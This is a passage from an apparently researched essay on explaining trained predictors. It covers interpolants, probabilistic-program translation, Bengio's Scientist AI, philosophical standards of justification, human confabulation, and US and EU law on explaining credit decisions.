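Here α is a chosen level of certainty, such as 0.98, and the statement I can involve only a chosen set of variables, such as the activations in one hidden layer. A is the statement that the input is a particular picture, and B is the statement that the network outputs 7. A network always computes the same activations for the same picture, so the first condition requires I to be true of that picture.

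McMillan tested this on a network that classified 98.2 percent of handwritten digits correctly. For ten pictures that the network classified as a 7, the interpolants set limits on an average of 3.2 of the 4,732 units in one layer. When a picture met an interpolant's limits, the network classified it as a 7 about 98 percent of the time. Each interpolant covered only about 12 percent of the pictures that the network classified as a 7, so the rest need other explanations.

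Limits on hidden units are hard to interpret, so McMillan looked for pixels that predicted whether each limit held. The resulting explanations used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. For a 7, they typically picked out the sharp corner at the upper right and the dark area around it. When a new picture matched an explanation, the network gave the predicted answer 99.6 percent of the time. But 51 percent of the 1,000 explanations matched none of the 40,000 pictures held back for testing, so the precision of those explanations is unknown.

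Unlike the sufficient reasons of Darwiche and Hirth, an interpolant does not guarantee its conclusion, because two probable steps need not lead to a probable conclusion. For example, every penguin is a bird and most birds can fly, but penguins can't. The units in an interpolant may also accompany the answer without helping to cause it, so McMillan calls interpolants statistical rather than causal explanations. Even intervening on the units could fail to reveal their role, because such short interpolants suggest that the network stores the same information in many places.

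### Translating the question into a program

Another way to make the route readable is to have a language model turn a question into a probabilistic program and leave the calculation to a separate inference engine. For the clinic example, the program might contain these lines:

1. The disease is present with probability 0.01.
2. The test is positive with probability 0.8 if the disease is present and 0.08 if it is absent.
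3. The test was positive.
4. How probable is the disease?

The engine applies Bayes's rule and returns 9.2 percent. Anyone can compare the lines with the original text, and running the program again always gives the same answer.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system of this kind. A language model translates each sentence into a condition or a query, guides a search for a program that can connect them, and helps evaluate the candidate programs. The inference engine does not receive the original question, so it cannot correct a bad translation.

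Suppose that, according to the text, 80 percent of patients with the disease test positive, but the model writes that 80 percent of patients who test positive have the disease. The engine will then return 80 percent instead of 9.2 percent. A careful reader can find this mistake in the program, but a missing dependence is harder to notice. If the test and the symptom both respond to the same inflammation but the program treats them as independent, it will give a patient with both findings a risk of 28.8 percent instead of about 13 percent, even if every line looks reasonable.

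A program may also cover only the last part of the reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to solve mathematical word problems with Prolog, a logic programming language. The model did its intermediate reasoning in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the final calculation. The program shows how that calculation works, but not why the model chose those numbers.

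Developers can test the translator separately. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates plain English into formal statements, and an engine then decides which conclusions hold, using legal-style argument rather than probability. Its developers accept a language model only if it passes every test in a fixed set on every run. Passing is strong evidence that the model translates the tested scenarios correctly, but weaker evidence that it will do so for new ones.

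#### Where the numbers come from

If the text does not state the probabilities, the language model has to supply them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested how well leading models do this. One kind of problem gives a news source's past record and its report of an event, X, and asks how probable the event is. In separate prompts, Potash asked for the probability that the source is careful, and for the probability of the event if the source is careful and if it is careless. The law of total probability combines these parts:

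P(X) = P(careful) × P(X | careful) + P(careless) × P(X | careless)

The combined answers in Potash are what an inference engine would return if the model supplied the parts, although Potash did not use one. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the combined ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gaps were close to zero for all seven models on artificial problems that stated every probability. For some models, the gaps were largest when the evidence used words such as "usually" and the question joined several claims.

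For five models, Potash also compared both answers with the correct one on the 16 to 32 questions per model where the two differed most from each other. The errors are in natural log odds, so an error of 1 means the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

| Model | Average error of the direct answer | Average error of the combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
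| GLM 5.3 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.75 | 1.09 |

On these questions, exact arithmetic would have helped Gemini and made Haiku and DeepSeek less accurate. DeepSeek's errors were mainly in its priors. A user could see and replace such a prior, which is impossible with a direct answer, but an inference engine does not by itself make the answer better.

A language model can also propose a readable hypothesis that is false. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), models with up to 32 billion parameters helped search for a program that explained examples of inputs and outputs. When the search began with a single example, 34 to 63 percent of runs settled on a wrong program and 17 to 33 percent on a right one. Runs that returned a program had typically used two or three examples, too few to rule out many alternatives.

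### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal, Scientist AI, would apply explicit hypotheses to almost any question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Ideally, each answer would be the posterior predictive over all theories.

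No computer can go through all possible theories, so the plan is to train a network to approximate the result of doing so. In this approach, called amortised inference, the network does the heavy computation once, during training, and then answers each new query quickly, as prior-fitted networks do for tables. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the training might use GFlowNets, which train a network to propose theories in proportion to a score such as their posterior probability.

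Amortised inference can work well on limited problems. *Position* (2026) cites a transformer by Reuter and colleagues that came close to the best sampling methods on two standard families of statistical models. It also warns that approximate inference in deep networks can break Bayes's rule even when the design is labelled Bayesian.

#### The 2026 design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of this approach. One network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given other statements. Another, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might be relevant. The Predictor can estimate the probability directly or by averaging over these possible facts.

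For example, a doctor asks how likely her patient is to be diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within a year. The Explainer proposes "the patient has an undetected tumour". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 2 percent, and gives the diagnosis a probability of 60 percent if there is a tumour and 0.05 percent if there isn't. The answer is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.0005, or about 1.2 percent. The possible tumour is an operative reason for this answer, because the answer is calculated from its probability. The doctor could also add that gallstones account for the patient's complaint. Delphi-2M's fixed vocabulary did not allow such additions.

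If the Predictor's direct answer to the same question were 5 percent, the two routes would give contradictory answers. The training is meant to penalize such contradictions, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would increase the loss. The design also records most text as "someone claimed X" instead of "X". The Predictor then has to estimate whether X is true, while an ordinary language model learns what people would write about it.

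However, the Explainer has to propose the right possibilities. If none of its explanations includes a tumour, the average leaves the tumour out, just as the sprinkler network left out the neighbour's bucket. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor's activations could contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements. They say their design only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model has learned but does not output.

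Progress since 2025 has been mainly in theory and funding. The 2026 paper proves results about the design under stated assumptions, but it gives only requirements, and no finished algorithm, for separating claims from facts. Its argument for accuracy relies on unlimited computation and on assumptions about language that still need testing. LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers and computing power. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

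*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that existing systems for automating research usually judge hypotheses by rules of thumb or experimental scores, without tracking how probable each one is.

### The network that remains

A doctor using any of these systems may still want to know why an X-ray scored 0.9 for a mass, why a program contains a prior of 1 percent that the text never stated, or why the Predictor gave a hidden tumour a probability of 2 percent. Each number came from a trained network whose weights are no easier to read than Delphi-2M's. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the short-term plans for Scientist AI use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine.

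Defenders of these designs can reply that the user is left with a smaller question, often one she can check. She can look for the mass on the X-ray without knowing how the network found it, and she can compare the program with the text. A radiologist may not be able to explain how she recognizes a mass either, but her colleagues trust her because they can look at the same X-ray and she has usually been right. Explicit probabilistic inference also starts from premises it doesn't justify.

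This reply works less well for the hidden tumour. The doctor can't see it, and one patient's outcome would hardly test a probability of 2 percent. Researchers would have to follow many patients with similar estimates and count how many had tumours. They can compare the Predictor's direct answers with its averages much sooner, and Potash found that language models' answers were less accurate where the two disagreed more. But a model can be consistently wrong, so agreement between the two doesn't show that an answer is accurate.

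Checkable steps also need suitable data. Researchers could not train a concept bottleneck version of Delphi-2M on "hidden tumour" because they lack the labels, which a probe would also need. They could restrict the model to concepts that doctors can verify, such as jaundice or weight loss, if the records covered them. The model would then lose whatever else it infers from a patient's history, unless its designers let that information pass through the bottleneck unlabelled.

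## Which standard of reason a trained predictor can meet

When a radiologist can't say how she recognized a mass, her colleagues may accept her word because she has usually been right. Some philosophers think such a record is enough to justify a belief. Others think a person has a reason for a claim only if they can defend it.

### Defending a claim

The stricter view goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in 1956 that to credit people with knowledge is to treat them as able to justify what they say. Robert Brandom developed this into a theory called inferentialism, in which a person who makes a claim commits herself to whatever follows from it, and other people may ask what entitles her to it. If she can't answer a good challenge, she loses the entitlement. Brandom thinks a claim also gets its meaning from what follows from it and what would justify it. On this view, a parrot that squawks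 "red" at red things may be perfectly reliable, but it doesn't have the concept of red, because it can't infer that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

A Bayesian network meets part of this standard. It computes what follows from each finding, and a finding stops counting as evidence for one cause once another accounts for it. But in the ASIA network, "tuberculosis" connects only to the other variables in the graph. A doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis must also accept that the patient may infect her family, but ASIA cannot derive this. The network also cannot answer a challenge to its premises. If a colleague objects that tuberculosis is rarer in this town than the prior implies, the person who chose the prior has to defend it or change it. By Brandom's standard, the modeller has the reasons whose consequences the network computes.

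Delphi-2M is further from meeting the standard. Its developers can defend their data and training method, but nobody can defend the weights behind one patient's 19-fold increase in risk the way that modeller could defend her prior, because nobody chose those weights.

Language models are the most plausible candidates among trained predictors. Beisbart discusses the philosopher Hills's list of six abilities that a person needs to understand why something happened. She must be able to follow someone else's explanation, put it in her own words, infer the outcome from the explanation, infer the explanation from the outcome, and make both inferences when the facts are slightly different. With suitable software, a Bayesian network can make all these inferences about its own variables, but it can't follow or rephrase an explanation. A language model can produce text that seems to show all six abilities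 on almost any subject.

Under inferentialism, a model can also give a good reason that misdescribes how it reached its answer, which looked like a serious failing earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 did not accurately describe how it added 36 and 59, but it still proves that the answer is 95. People often defend a belief with an argument they thought of later, and an inferentialist can accept the argument if it survives challenges.

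A harder requirement is to accept what follows from a claim. A model fails it if its answers put each of two rivers as longer than the other. GPT-5.5 also fails it when it can't reason first and sometimes chooses actions that don't follow from a stated probability. How much such failures count against a model is a matter of degree, as it is for an inconsistent person, and better models may have fewer of them.

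The other objection is that a language model doesn't commit itself to anything. A doctor who gives bad advice may have to withdraw it, apologize or give up her licence, and she is still responsible for it in later conversations. Unless its developers store earlier conversations, a language model has no access to what it asserted in them, and nobody can hold it to account as they would a doctor. Brandom treats commitment as a social status, so more accurate answers wouldn't remove this objection.

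A person or organization can take on the commitment instead. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, similarly proposes holding public agencies that use AI in their decisions to the standard of explanation that already applies to human officials, so that the agencies remain fully responsible and people can question them in ordinary language. The agencies would then need enough information from the model to answer honestly.

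### Being reliable

Reliabilists don't require people to be able to defend their beliefs. D. M. Armstrong compared a person who simply perceives that something is so to a thermometer that shows the right temperature. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a doctor who reads 39°C on a reliable thermometer is justified in believing that her patient has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works.

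To be reliable, a model that outputs probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 2 in 100 of the patients it gives a 2 percent risk fall ill. It must also give higher risks to the patients who later fall ill, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be calibrated but useless. Researchers can test both properties without examining the network's internal workings. A Bayesian network has to pass the same tests, since exact arithmetic with a bad prior gives bad predictions.

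One research team argues that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people may harm social welfare when the algorithms are inscrutable but more accurate. The Psychologist, which reports this view, agrees that a solid record would ease concerns but stresses that the argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate.

A good record gives the doctor a reason to trust an estimate, but it doesn't show what in this patient's case supports it. She needs to know that when she has evidence of her own. Suppose the model gives a 2 percent risk of pancreatic cancer, and she notices a symptom that is ten times as common in patients who have the cancer. If the symptom adds something new to what the model used, the risk rises to about 17 percent. If the model already had the same information from a related diagnosis, the risk may still be 2 percent. The model's record can be excellent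 in either case, so she can't use it to decide whether to adjust the estimate. If two models with equally good records give the same patient risks of 1 and 10 percent, she can't tell from their records which is right.

It is also unclear which cases should count toward a model's success rate. A model that is right for 950 of 1,000 patients has a success rate of 95 percent, but it might be right for 873 of the 900 patients with hospital records (97 percent) and only 77 of the 100 without them (77 percent). A patient without hospital records belongs both to the full group of 1,000 and to the group of 100, and the two success rates support different degrees of trust. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The doctor should normally use the narrower group if it is large enough to give a dependable rate, but she first has to suspect that hospital records matter.

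The problem is worse under new conditions. A mercury thermometer may be accurate through decades of mild winters, but it can't measure anything below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. Someone can predict this failure from knowing that the thermometer works by the expansion of a liquid, but not from its record alone. Similarly, a doctor who knew that a model relied on hospital entries would expect errors at a clinic that keeps its records differently. A reliabilist can reply that our knowledge of mercury also rests on methods with good records. This is true, but the thermometer's own record was still not enough to predict the failure.

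### Whether people do any better

People's accounts of their own judgments are often wrong too. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but about 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had affected them.

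In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words before answering seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. They tended to explain their answers by something other than the word pairs, such as Tide being the best-known brand.

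The design is much like the cue test for language models and has the same weakness. If 10 percent of students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after the cue may have explained it correctly. The shoppers' denials may also be less mistaken than they look. If they examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the later pair whenever two seemed equally good, position affected the choice only through their comparisons, which is what they reported.

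These experiments also don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. A comment on the blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse your uninterpretable model* quotes work from 1980 by Ericsson and Simon. They attributed inaccurate reports to questions about information that people never attended to. People asked such questions have to infer their mental processes instead of remembering them. A doctor who consciously ruled out three diseases may remember doing so, even if she can't say how she recognized the shadow on the scan.

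#### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge justifies a sentence by citing practical reasons, and nobody expects her to explain how her neurons produced the decision. They want similar explanations from algorithms. They prefer to explain an algorithm's behaviour in terms of beliefs and aims, which Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, rather than in terms of its internal structure.

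Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that such explanations can leave out what matters most. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing doesn't reveal that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which engineers needed to know to prevent another crash.

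Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the design of a brain can matter too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any intention does. But people can usually inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and because they control the algorithm's design, they are more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should be held to a higher standard by default, although other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque model, can override that default.

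Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns networks whose internal features match no human concept. A network that detects dogs might depend on a strange arithmetical combination of pixels. Nobody could say what the network "believed", and an approximate explanation in familiar terms might not be faithful to how it works. They call such a network a proper black box and say that only its design can explain its outputs.

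This second argument is weaker than the first. Researchers can test whether a network's features match human concepts, and in some networks they have found activations that work like probabilities of hidden states. The design of a trained network explains much less than the design of an aircraft's control system does. For example, the number of layers in Delphi-2M doesn't explain why one patient's risk is high. The training data sometimes explain more, as when gaps in the hospital records affected the predictions for septicaemia.

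In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that algorithms are as transparent as people. But he argues that human opacity is less dangerous because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

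The comparison is less clear for a single fixed model. If a thousand hospitals use the same network, its decisions are more uniform than those of a thousand doctors, and researchers can test it on the same case repeatedly. But every hospital will share its mistakes, whereas different doctors' mistakes may partly cancel out. Hill's point about rapid change applies when developers replace the network, since experience with the old version may not carry over to the new one.

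Evidence of human confabulation shows that people also give unfaithful explanations, but that doesn't mean we should accept such explanations from machines, especially when we could get better ones.

### What the law requires

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before neural networks were common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason.

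American law thus requires a lender to give the operative reason for its decision, but not to show that it is a supporting reason. The lender may have to tell an applicant that her length of residence counted, for example, but not why it should predict whether she will repay a loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It told lenders that they had to give applicants specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for the lenders to identify those reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

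The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the grounds were general: guidance that went beyond the law was unlawful, and the agency should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, but the agency's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer in force.

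#### The European ruling

European law gives people a more general right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

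The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A Bayesian lender therefore couldn't satisfy the ruling by printing out its whole calculation, even though every step would be readable. The Court added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

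The Austrian court's appointed expert had asked for much more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these, the customer could have checked whether the explanation was true. A short statement that a higher income would have changed the decision is easier to understand but harder to check, and Dun & Bradstreet's first explanation shows why checking matters. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a partial remedy in which a company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

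#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The data protection rules behind this ruling concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of any decision that significantly affects them, if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Annex III includes assessments of creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. An insurer that used Delphi-2M to set prices could therefore owe its customers an explanation, but a hospital that used it as a medical device generally would not under Article 86, because medical devices fall under a different annex.

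It is uncertain whether people can already use this right. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. These seem to include Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until that rule takes effect, and a court may have to decide.

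### Which technical accounts would satisfy the law

Reasons are easiest to extract from a scorecard that adds up points for separate factors. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another is to use the average for all applicants instead. In this invented example, the pass mark is 75.

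| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 35 | 5 | 42 | 12 |
| Debts | 20 | 22 | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 77 | 17 | 83 | 23 |

The main reason for refusing the applicant is her short credit history by the first method and her payment record by the second. Both answers are accurate because the methods compare her with different people. A lender that uses SHAP on a neural network can produce a similar list of reasons, which also depends on the baseline, but it should confirm the list by changing the listed inputs and running the model again.

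The European ruling suggests a different account, a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant is 15 points short, so 15 more points for either her payment record or her credit history would have been enough. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that asking which nearby inputs would have led to a different decision is narrower than asking why the model made this one. A counterfactual explanation leaves out how the model treats people who are very different from her.

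It can also leave out something she would object to. If the scorecard took points away for her postcode, the lender could truthfully tell her to improve her payment record and never mention the postcode. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) warn that counterfactual explanations can mislead the public about a model's normative features. They propose that organizations also explain the goals the algorithm was designed to serve.

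Sufficient reasons would cover a case that both methods can miss, in which an applicant has large debts and recent missed payments, and either alone would be enough for a refusal. If the model is small enough for the lender to compute its sufficient reasons, the lender can report both the debts and the missed payments to her and accurately explain the refusal.

A language model could turn any of these results into a readable letter. If it had only the application and the decision, its letter could describe factors that did not affect the decision. Such a letter would fail both the American requirement to report the factors actually considered and the European requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. The lender would have to give the language model the results of the analysis and check that the letter reported them correctly.

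A lender can also choose a model that is easier to explain. The post on the statistics blog argues that our inability to understand people is no excuse for using models we can't understand, because people build models and can make them simpler. One commenter, who was estimating the fire risk of electricity poles and wires, found that a simple logistic regression predicted as well as the more complex models he had tried. This is one anecdote, and a simple model will sometimes be less accurate. But a lender can compare simple and complex models on its own records before deciding it needs a network whose refusals are hard to explain.
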